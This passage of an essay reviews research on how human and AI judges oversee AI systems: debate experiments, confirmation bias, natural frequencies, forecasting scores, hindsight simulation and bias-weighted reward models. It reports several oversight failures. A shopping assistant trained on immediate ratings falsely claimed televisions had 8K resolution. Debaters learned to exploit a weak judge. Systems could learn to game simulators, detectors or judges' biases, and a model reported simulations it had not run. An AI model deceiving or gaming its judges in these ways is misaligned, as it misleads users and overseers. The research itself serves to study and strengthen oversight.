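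Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of consultancies and 8.6 per cent of debates. Judges who began with a wrong answer corrected it about equally often with either method.

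Rahman's figures can also be roughly compared with open consultancy if we assume that a consultant is equally persuasive when it chooses its own answer. The table shows how often judges would accept that answer.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 84% | 63% |
| Debate | 70% | 30% |

An opposing AI makes judges reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones. If the system were right about 70 per cent of the time, judges would be equally accurate with or without an opponent. If it were right more often, they would make fewer mistakes without one. But a developer may care more about the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which debate would still reduce. With a system that is right 75 per cent of the time, about one in five accepted answers would be wrong without an opponent, compared with about one in eight with an opponent.

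Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate, though it remained poor. Their average Brier score was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. Always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

The debaters seem to have corrected judges mostly with facts. Two language models that classified the arguments agreed that debaters had used conflicting evidence on about two-thirds of the claims. The models agreed that debaters had argued about inconsistencies or fallacies on only 7 or 8 per cent.

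Carro and colleagues chose technologies that few people know much about. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question in three short turns, and each person judged one debate. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate, but went from 51 to 49 per cent with consultancy.

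The debate group started below 50 per cent, so it might have improved somewhat by guessing again. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because a second group, which started at 52 per cent, rose to 63 after reading the debates, although this rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The second group then discussed the debates but did not improve further.

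Among AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. If so, debate will help less when a judge has the facts but draws the wrong conclusion from them.

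### Rhetoric in debates about detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tests whether a debater can gain from how it presents its case. The researchers used four detective stories with known solutions. For each story, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both set out the facts, argued their case and gave a rebuttal, and neither was allowed to invent evidence. The judges did not read the story.

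The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles. The anchoring style kept returning to that side's opening account of the facts. The second style was wordier and added a supporting reason, the third used legal and forensic jargon, and the fourth relied on fallacies such as attacking a distorted version of the other side's view. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others. Including the four originals, there were 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

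Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for wordiness. None of these was statistically significant, since only about 75 people judged each style, and the study could not show that any style worked better than another.

With an advantage of 8.6 points, the rewritten side would win about 59 per cent of otherwise even debates. This is close to the 60 per cent preference for detailed answers in an earlier example, which strong training made almost universal. In debate, however, both systems would learn the style, so its effects might cancel out. The experiment did not test this, because only one side used a style in each debate.

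Rewriting also seems to have helped only the side that spoke second. The first speaker won 71 per cent of the original debates, 67 per cent of those in which its own case had been rewritten, and 50 per cent of those in which its opponent's case had been rewritten. The 8.6 points are half the difference between the last two figures. Only 72 people judged the original debates, so the uneven effect could be due to chance.

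Even in the original debates, judges named the culprit only about half the time, no better than guessing, so the debater arguing for the truth had no clear advantage in these stories. One story, about a stolen necklace, shows how a judge can miss a clue in plain view. The thief's pointed heels had left marks in a thick carpet, while the innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict, 29 were right, compared with only 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of those 16 had decided that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets.

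Few judges noticed the rewriting. After giving their verdict, 30 per cent correctly identified the side with the biased presentation, and 11 per cent identified the style. Judges reported bias in 55 per cent of the rewritten debates, but also in 49 per cent of the originals. Those who identified the biased side had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for other judges, but they were no better at identifying the style. Noticing the bias may have protected them, but people may also be quicker to call a side biased once they have rejected it.

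Confidence also did not identify the good judges, since the most confident were right less than half the time. In debates run by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent when they kept only the verdicts with at least 85 per cent confidence, about a quarter of the total. A developer would have to check which pattern holds for its own judges before giving confident ones more weight.

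Speaking order appeared to matter more than any of the styles. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. However, each story always used the same order, so the two stories in which the true side spoke first may have been easier. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29 to 72 per cent across the four stories. Earlier work by Carro and colleagues found an advantage for the second speaker. In their 2026 study, they had both debaters write at the same time and used every debate in both orders, which prevents either advantage from favouring one answer.

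Three features of the detective experiment limit what it shows about debate as an oversight method. The researchers first had six language models judge the rewritten debates, and kept a version only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore apply to arguments selected much as training would select them, not to these styles in general. The researchers also left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent answered the original argument and had no chance to expose the rewritten one. Finally, the researchers prescribed the styles, so the experiment cannot show whether training would produce them. However, Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge improved at mathematics and also learned to exploit the judge.

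Only the anchoring style resembles one of the probability errors, and the resemblance is loose because the anchor was an account of the facts, not a number.

### Judges who do their own research

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave judges far more time than most raters get. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75 per cent.

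Half the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These participants were right 73 per cent of the time and the others were right 74 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Anyone who had accepted every answer without doing any research would have been right about as often.

Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's correct answers and, to a lesser extent, its wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants said they had become more confident in the AI's answer because they had found nothing to contradict it.

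It can be reasonable for a judge to become surer of an answer after finding nothing that contradicts it. Suppose the answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and a layperson's research turns up no contradiction for 95 per cent of right answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones. Finding no contradiction should then raise that chance to 78 per cent. A judge who overestimates the research, and thinks it would expose half of all wrong answers, would mistakenly raise it to 85 per cent.

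The rise in average confidence in the wrong answers in this experiment is harder to defend. Evidence that a judge weighs correctly cannot be expected to raise confidence in wrong answers on average, because large drops for the answers it shows to be wrong should outweigh small rises for the rest. There were only 12 wrong answers, so the participants may have had bad luck with what they found online, but the result is consistent with people giving too much weight to finding nothing.

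Some participants may also have counted GPT-4's record twice. One who could not resolve a legal question had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided" because AI is usually right. That is a sensible use of a base rate. But someone who becomes 75 per cent confident on reading the answer because GPT-4 is usually right, and then more confident after fruitless research for the same reason, has counted the same evidence twice. The study did not measure how many people did this.

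GPT-4's research questions may have failed because many of them were poor. For the 12 problems GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of its suggested research questions were likely to help a layperson find the mistake. GPT-4 had no incentive to steer people away from its errors, but a system rewarded for approval might learn to suggest checks that its answer would pass.

A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that confidence in wrong answers also rose among the last 39 participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. It also describes ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73 per cent accuracy, the same as the people with guidance, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment.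 Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern would make sense if GPT-4's answers had replaced separate mistakes with shared ones. Everyone who accepts all its answers makes the same 12 mistakes, so pooling their verdicts cannot remove those mistakes.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four such questions with an older model that was right on three of them. Half the participants first read an argument for each possible answer, which amounts to a very short debate. On average, they multiplied their odds in favour of the model's answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for those who had not read the arguments. The appropriate figure for a source that is right 75 per cent of the time is 3, if the discussion adds no further evidence.

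Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the arguments and 69 per cent without them, a difference that was not significant. The model scored 75 per cent. The probabilities people gave were slightly less accurate with the arguments. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model.

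A 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic had seemed more promising. People who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, and the researchers thought that questioning the model closely had contributed. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on exam-style questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered wrongly (5.6), and that people who had sent no messages did best.

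Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person knows 30 per cent of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, while the model is right 60 per cent of the time on both kinds of question. The person alone scores about 48 per cent and the model 60. Together they score 72 per cent, even though the person catches none of the model's mistakes on unfamiliar questions. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

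The number of messages is weak evidence for this explanation, because harder questions may lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also did not appear in questions about long stories, which nobody had time to read in full. People could not have known those answers beforehand, so the improvement on those questions must have another cause.

### When the flaw is an error about probability

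None of these experiments tested whether an opponent could correct base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy or correlation neglect. Older experiments suggest that a brief correction would often fail. The students in Enke's Nairobi experiment already had the base rate, and Enke and Zimmermann's participants knew that their reports overlapped, yet most people in both experiments answered wrongly. An opponent that says only that intrusions are rare, or that three articles rest on one press release, may not correct the judge either.

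A better opponent would do the calculation for the judge. In the earlier example of a suspicious login, it could point out that 100,000 logins include about 100 intrusions, and that the pattern appears in 99 of these and in 999 ordinary logins. The judge would then only have to follow the calculation, without knowing Bayes' rule. There is some reason to hope this would work, because in the groups that Charness and colleagues studied, people who saw the answer could explain it to the others.

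But nobody in those groups had a reason to defend the wrong answer. In a debate, the other system could reply that the login came from abroad at three in the morning, and that one in ten such logins is an intrusion. With that base rate, the same evidence gives a probability of 92 per cent instead of 9. Both calculations are correct. The debate has exposed the missing base rate, but the judge now has the harder task of deciding which group of logins to count and whether the one-in-ten figure is true.

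Training also rewards debaters for winning, whether or not they correct the judge's reasoning. Suppose that explaining the base rate would persuade 10 per cent of judges, while a vivid story about a false alarm would persuade 30 per cent. Training would then teach even the debater with the right answer to tell the story. Most studies of oversight would miss this, because they record only whether the verdict was right. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) offers material for a stricter test, because it includes flawed solutions in which experts have marked the errors. One part of it contains arguments that reach the right conclusion about whether a program works but misidentify its errors. A judge who accepts such an argument reaches the right verdict without finding the flaw, and might be persuaded as easily by a similar argument for the wrong verdict.

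## Changing what the judge sees and is asked

An opponent that turns percentages into counts may help a judge use a base rate, but the opponent is also trying to win. A developer could instead supply the counts, or change the judge's task in other ways that do not depend on either AI system arguing honestly.

### Counts instead of percentages

Suppose 1 per cent of the programs a system writes are flawed, and an automatic checker flags 90 per cent of flawed programs and 10 per cent of sound ones. Someone who neglects the base rate will conclude that a flagged program is probably flawed. The same facts look different as counts. Of 1,000 programs, 10 are flawed, and the checker flags 9 of these. It also flags 99 of the 990 sound programs. So 9 of the 108 flagged programs, or 8.3 per cent, are flawed.

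Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They follow a single group of cases, so every number already reflects the base rate. The judge only has to divide 9 by 9 + 99, whereas someone working from the percentages must first multiply each one by the right base rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that we can't tell whether people can reason by Bayes' rule without specifying the format of the information they receive. In their experiments, people with no statistical training used a Bayesian method for up to half of their answers when the problems used counts.

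The average benefit across studies is smaller. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) describes a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of twenty years of this research. According to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, the meta-analysis found that 4 per cent of people solved such problems when given probabilities and 24 per cent when given natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues found that many people had translated the counts back into percentages and tried to calculate with those.

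Some groups do much better. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students got 7 per cent of answers right when given probabilities and 45 per cent when given counts. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* shows that a diagram splitting the counted cases into branches helps further.

| Format | Correct, text only | Correct, tree diagram |
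|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 6% | 22% |
| Counts | 42% | 60% |

People who saw the tree with counts were also faster, with a median time of just under three minutes, compared with more than four and a half for either text version. The time saved matters when a rater has only a few minutes for each answer.

The format helps less when people are busy with something else. In *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning*, the benefit was no longer statistically significant when participants had to remember a demanding set of letters while reasoning. The format may also help less when a rater is trying to keep a long answer in mind. Skill with numbers also seems to matter, though the evidence conflicts on how. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 students and found that counts helped mainly those who were good with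 numbers. But the editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* describes a study in which grids of counts helped medical patients with poor numeracy the most.

Counts could also reduce correlation neglect. Suppose a second checker, built on the first, also flags 9 in 10 flawed programs and 1 in 10 sound ones. A judge who treats the two as independent will conclude that a program flagged by both has a 45 per cent chance of being flawed. But if the second checker flags all 9 of the flawed programs that the first flagged, and 95 of the 99 sound programs that the first flagged, the correct probability is 9 in 104, or 8.7 per cent. The judge can get this figure without thinking about independence from a table that counts the flawed and sound programs flagged by both checkers.

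If the developer has all these figures, it can print "8.3 per cent" so the judge doesn't have to do the arithmetic. The judge still needs to understand where the figure comes from, because they have to combine it with whatever they notice in the program.

If a persuader can choose which group of cases to count, it can get round this remedy by picking one with a favourable base rate. It can also make the counts out of date. In the example, the checker catches 9 of the 10 flawed programs, so 1 of the 892 programs it passes is flawed. If training teaches the system to write flaws that the checker misses, so that the checker catches only 1 of the 10, then 9 of the 900 programs it passes are flawed. A judge using the old table would underestimate the risk by a factor of about nine. The developer therefore has to choose the group, and has to redo the count after each round of training.

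### What the judge does first

Judges could see the base rate, or write it down, before they read an answer, to stop a convincing explanation from displacing it. Knowing the figure may not be enough, though. Participants in the engineer-lawyer experiment knew the proportions and used them correctly until they read a description. In a stronger version, judges would start with the base rate on a slider and move it as they read. Anchoring would then help by keeping their estimates near the base rate. The developer should supply the figure, since even doctors' estimates of a base rate can be wrong by a factor of twenty. The developer should also remove the system's statement that it is 95 per cent confident, which would be a rival anchor.

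To counter anchoring and the tendency to defer to the system, judges could also give their own verdict before they see the system's. Suppose the system is right on 75 per cent of two-choice questions, a judge working alone is right on 60 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. When the two agree, the odds that they are right are 3 × 1.5, or 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82 per cent. When they disagree, the system's answer has a 67 per cent chance of being right, so a developer could check those answers more closely. If the judge instead reads the system's answer first and always accepts it, they agree on every question, and a developer can only assume that each answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right.

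No one seems to have tested either procedure directly with people who rate AI outputs, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. The freelancers in Recchia's experiment estimated the probability of each answer before they read GPT-4's, and were still no more accurate than GPT-4. Making a first estimate evidently does not stop people from abandoning it. It does give the developer a record that the system's explanation could not have influenced, although that record is of little use if the question was so hard that the judge was guessing.

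An AI assistant that helps the judge raises the same problem. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) described raters who checked facts with an AI research assistant. Such help can raise their average accuracy but make them less accurate than they would be alone when the assistant is wrong. Her team was considering withholding the assistant's verdict, showing all its search results instead of only those it cited, or showing reasoning for several verdicts. She gave no figures. Withholding the verdict would remove one source of undue influence, but an assistant that chooses the evidence can still make its verdict obvious.

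A simpler measure is to randomise the order in which judges see the answers. Suppose judges choose the first of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time. If one system's answers always come first, it gains an advantage that averaging over many comparisons doesn't remove. If the order is random, each system comes first about half the time, and the bias averages out. The system still controls the order of evidence within its answer. A developer could ask for evidence as a list of separate items and shuffle them, but an argument in which each step depends on the last would stop making sense.

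### Rating the steps and checking that they fit

To counter the overrating of detailed explanations, a developer can ask the judge how probable each step is, given that the earlier ones are true, and multiply the answers. The product has to be calculated rather than estimated by intuition, because the obstetricians whom Arkes and colleagues asked about the steps first still overrated the whole sequence. Multiplying their estimates would have removed that excess, but not any error in the estimates for individual steps.

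The product depends on how the system divides its explanation. If a judge gives every step 80 per cent regardless of its length, an explanation in five steps gets 33 per cent, while the same explanation in two longer steps gets 64 per cent. A system rewarded for the product would learn to write fewer and larger steps, which are harder to check. The reward would also discourage long, careful arguments, because a judge who never goes above 95 per cent would give a chain of twenty certain steps only 36 per cent. Someone other than the system should therefore divide the explanation, and judges need to be willing to call a step certain. The product is also the probability that the whole explanation is correct, and a conclusion may be true even if one step is false.

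A developer can also check whether a judge's probabilities are consistent with one another. The philosopher Frank Ramsey's test, from 1926, is whether someone could make a Dutch book against the judge, meaning a set of bets that the judge should consider fair but that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a judge gives one team a 60 per cent chance of winning a final and the other 50 per cent. The judge should then be willing to pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the first team wins, and 50 pence for a similar ticket on the second. Together the tickets cost £1.10, but they pay only £1 whichever team wins. A judge who thinks an explanation is more probable than one of its steps can lose money in the same way.

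A judge can fail such a test without having a systematic bias. According to *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), random variation in people's estimates is enough to produce conjunction errors. Suppose a judge's estimates average 30 per cent for a claim and 28 per cent for the same claim with an added detail, and each estimate typically varies by 10 points. The judge will then rate the detailed version higher about 44 per cent of the time, even though the average estimates are in the right order. Comparing averages over many such pairs would separate noise from bias.

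Passing the test proves even less, because someone who ignores the base rate in the taxicab problem and answers 80 per cent for Green and 20 per cent for Blue is still consistent. A developer can catch this error by comparing the judge's average probability over many claims with the share of claims that are true, estimated by checking a sample. In the earlier model of persuasion, 30 per cent of claims are true, and the system's best policy leads a judge who gives the base rate half its proper weight to accept 76 per cent of claims, each at a probability of 50 per cent. The judge's average is then 38 per cent, which is 8 points too high. Three copies of the same evidence would raise the average to 41 per cent. A persuader with many signals could hide the discrepancy by making some true claims look doubtful, as Levy and colleagues showed to be possible, but the judge would then accept fewer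 claims.

### Scoring forecasts by what happens

Some claims need no judge, because events will show whether they were right. If a system forecasts that a law will pass by March, a developer can wait until March and score the forecast. By the Brier score, the squared error used in the forecasting tournaments, a forecast of 95 per cent scores 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.9025 if it does not. If a forecaster says p and the event's true probability is q, then

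expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for stating any probability other than q. A system that says it is 95 per cent confident in claims that are true 43 per cent of the time averages 0.52. If it said 43 per cent, it would average 0.25. Statisticians call a score proper when forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Confident wording raises readers' estimates of an answer but does not improve such a score.

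Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 questions about past events whose outcomes were unavailable to the model. The model was given news published before a cut-off date, reasoned about the question and gave a probability. A second model used later news to determine what had happened. It never saw the forecast or the reasoning, so the first model had no way to persuade it. The reward was the log score, another proper score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the Brier score from 0.247, hardly better than always answering 50 per cent, to 0.179. A model seven times larger without this training scored 0.211.

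The method also works when a system gathers its own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a small model search the web for material published before each question's cut-off. They rewarded it by Brier score on more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a betting site. Training improved the model's calibration, the match between its probabilities and how often events happened, by 30 to 40 per cent. It also reduced search attempts per question from 3.8 to 2.25.

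A system can still satisfy a proper score in unhelpful ways. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that had to give an answer and the probability that it was right. With the Brier score as its only reward, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 per cent of the time, because a correct guess made with low confidence earned so little. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4 per cent. Long training on outcomes can also push forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). The log score penalises extreme forecasts that prove wrong more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.1 per cent loses 50 per cent more than a forecast of 1 per cent by the log score, but less than 2 per cent more by the Brier score.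 *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) argues more generally that scores with the same ideal answer can train a model differently when data are limited.

The explanation that accompanies a forecast receives no score of its own. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding single outcomes can encourage reasoning that rationalises them. If a bad argument leads to a forecast of 90 per cent and the event happens, training reinforces the argument too. Luck averages out over thousands of questions, but a system could still learn to report its probabilities honestly and explain them misleadingly, and the explanations may sway a judge who reads them along with the forecasts.

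Often no outcome arrives in time to score an estimate. A contract clause may matter only in a dispute ten years later, or never. Nobody may ever learn for certain why a payment service failed, or whether a rejected design would have worked. A claim that a new training method makes future systems safe is hard to score until those systems exist, which may be too late for the score to be useful. Rare events are also hard to score. If one login in 1,000 is an intrusion, a system that always estimates the probability at 0 per cent has an average Brier score only 0.000001 worse than one that always estimates it at 0.1 per cent. The log score would give the first system an infinite penalty, but only when an intrusion occurs and somebody notices it.

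### Showing judges the consequences

When outcomes take a long time to appear, a developer can simulate them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that a person who rates advice as soon as they receive it is rating a prediction of how it will turn out, and that the adviser can influence this prediction. In their method, a model simulates what the user does next and what follows, and the judge rates the advice only after seeing the result. The judge makes fewer predictions, so all errors about probability have less effect, though the method does not correct any particular one.

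The main test was a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products, while the customer did not. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, for example. Buying nothing was worth 0 and buying an unsuitable product −1. A suitable product was worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings from simulated customers, their satisfaction rose while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, this assistant falsely claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

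Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one assistant or the other.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor guide, because people liked the two assistants equally well until they found out what they had bought.

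The AI system's own model of the world can produce the simulation, provided that the model has no access to the conversation. The assistant's claims then have no effect on the simulated outcome, so lying about a product cannot improve that outcome. But this protects only against persuasion, and training can still select for answers that exploit the simulator's fixed mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a cheap battery will last for years, an assistant that recommends the battery will earn good ratings.

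Another gap in the human study is that people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so an assistant that talked customers out of good products would have received no correction. The outcome was also easy to simulate, since it depended on simple facts like whether a television has 8K resolution. Simulating the consequences of a legal strategy or a research plan would require much of the knowledge that the judge lacks.

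### AI systems as judges

Since people find these problems so hard, a developer could give them to an AI system that finds them easier. Early models were poor candidates. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) found that GPT-3 gave the usual wrong answer to the Linda problem, although it did account for the base rate in the taxicab problem. Models improved greatly over two years. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put ten classic questions about beliefs to three versions of Google's Gemini. The oldest, Gemini 1.0 Pro, answered two correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

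By 2026, leading models had few problems with the standard tests. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never broke the conjunction rule in English, and Mistral Large broke it 10 per cent of the time. A less famous rule is that a probability should keep moving in the same direction as a cause grows stronger. All five models tested, including these three, broke that rule in 28 to 33 per cent of cases.

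Good results on famous problems can therefore be misleading. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns quick choices and probabilities for other software to use. Jev answered a problem like Linda's correctly in all 500 trials, but when they edited the problem without changing its logic, it was wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95 per cent. Across 30 further versions it was wrong 54 per cent of the time, with nine versions always producing the wrong answer and eleven always the right one. Jev answers without reasoning step by step, so it may do worse than slower models, but its speed and low cost would also make such a model attractive for judging millions of outputs.

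Reasoning before answering makes models' probability judgments much more accurate. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on invented families of proteins and laboratory tests, so that no model could already know the answers, and supplied all the base rates and probabilities. After a few test results, models that answered immediately were far from the answer Bayes' rule gives, while recent models that reasoned first were almost exactly right. In a harder version that required a computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could run code, it wrote a suitable simulation and came close to the correct answer.

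People can sometimes improve their judgments by averaging several of their own guesses, and Jhang (2026) tested this remedy on language models in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. The newest models in the study, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were already nearly perfect on simple base-rate problems. Four other models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4, had more room to improve. Some of their questions required Bayes' rule, and others asked for the combined success rate of two groups, with the figures stated as either successes or failures. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

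| What the model had to provide | Bayes questions | Combined rates |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Worked arithmetic, then an estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for several estimates almost eliminated the errors on combined rates but increased them on the Bayes questions. Asking for weights as well added further error because it changed the estimates themselves. The weighted averaging had little effect, since ignoring the weights changed the result by only about 0.05 points. Worked arithmetic was best for both kinds of question, and a developer can check it.

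General warnings about bias are less dependable. Bini and colleagues found that telling a model to think like a rational investor helped modestly. Huang and colleagues found that warnings greatly reduced models' preference for the first option in a list but lowered their accuracy by 4.4 points on problems involving base rates, anchoring and similar errors. In the three older models they tested, the order of two options also determined the choice in 30 to 66 per cent of comparisons, so randomising the order of options is as necessary for AI judges as for people.

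Whether a model judges related claims together also matters. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate chats, the models' answers usually allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the cases. In a single chat, the figure fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 1 case in 30 for a Gemma 4 model. Jhang likewise found that asking for related probabilities together lowered three newer models' estimates for a conjunction, relative to one of its parts, by 2.3 to 3.4 points. An AI judge that rates each answer in a fresh chat may therefore give contradictory verdicts. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updating drifts away from Bayes' rule as an interaction goes on, so very long chats have their own drawback.

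A model that reasons well about probability may still rate others poorly for doing the same. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models used base rates quite accurately in their own answers but then rated a person who had done the same as incompetent and immoral. If an AI judge marks down answers for using base rates, training on its scores will teach systems to leave them out.

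None of these tests covered correlation neglect, and all used questions that researchers had written. A system in training writes its own and can try many wordings on the same judge. Nine of the 30 versions always misled Jev. If the wordings of a single claim varied as much in their effect, five chosen at random would have an 83 per cent chance of including one that always misled it, and training would reinforce that wording.

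## Protocols designed for a judge who is sometimes wrong

Counts, sliders and simulated outcomes are meant to prevent judges' mistakes, but none of them prevents every mistake. Some researchers therefore assume that some verdicts will be wrong, and try to design the training or the debate so that those errors do less harm.

### Giving doubtful verdicts less weight

A standard reward model treats all verdicts as equally reliable. Researchers can relax this by adding a rationality parameter, λ, to the formula that links rewards to verdicts:

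logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers A to B = λ × (r(A) − r(B)).

When λ is 1, this is the original formula, and a reward difference of 1 gives the judge a 73 per cent chance of picking the better answer. When λ is 0.1, the chance is about 52 per cent, so the judge is almost guessing. A verdict with a low λ is weak evidence about the rewards, so the reward model adjusts to it only slightly. If the two answers start with equal rewards, the adjustment is proportional to λ.

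Lowering λ equally for all verdicts does not correct a shared bias. If three verdicts in four favour a biased answer, they outweigh the fourth by three to one whatever value of λ they all share. The biased verdicts need a lower λ than the sound one, so someone has to identify which verdicts are biased.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a language model does this. It reads each comparison and estimates the probability D that the judge's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The parameter for that verdict is then

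λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the value of D at which λ falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With a θ of 0.5 and a k of 10, a verdict that is 80 per cent likely to be biased gets a λ of about 0.05, and one that is 20 per cent likely gets 0.95. Three biased verdicts then have a combined weight of 0.14 against 0.95 for the sound one, and the reward model learns to prefer the sound answer. Because D depends on the answer the judge chose and not only on the question, a judge who gets a puzzle like Linda's right keeps full influence.

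The team tested this on about 30,000 questions covering some 30 biases. They paired a sound answer to each question with a biased one and generated verdicts that favoured the biased answer in a chosen share of cases. The table shows how often a model trained on those verdicts gave the sound answer. Without this training, the model did so 42.4 per cent of the time.

| Verdicts favouring the biased answer | λ fixed at 1 | λ varied by verdict |
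|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When three in four verdicts were biased, fixing λ at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, or choosing it at random, did no better than fixing it at 1, as expected from the arithmetic above. On a second collection, which includes base-rate and conjunction problems, 49.2 per cent of answers were sound with the varied λ, compared with 9 to 10 per cent with the fixed values. That test had only 21 questions, and the gain of about 8 points over the untrained model could be due to chance.

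The method's success depended on how well its detector recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that the detector recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, sound answers rose by over 80 points compared with standard training. For the four that it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time, they rose by a point at most. The team also improved the detector's results by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases it consistently got backwards, and reversing its estimates for those.

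The design of the test also makes the method look more useful than it is. Each pair contained one sound answer and one biased answer, so recognising the bias amounted to recognising the right answer. A developer with a detector that good could use it to judge the answers without human judges. The method would be more valuable where a model can tell that a verdict looks biased without knowing which answer is correct, but the experiment did not include such cases. The team did show that the method still did more good than harm when random noise was added to the detector's estimates. However, a system in training would come to favour the biased answers that the detector misses, and random noise does not reproduce that effect.

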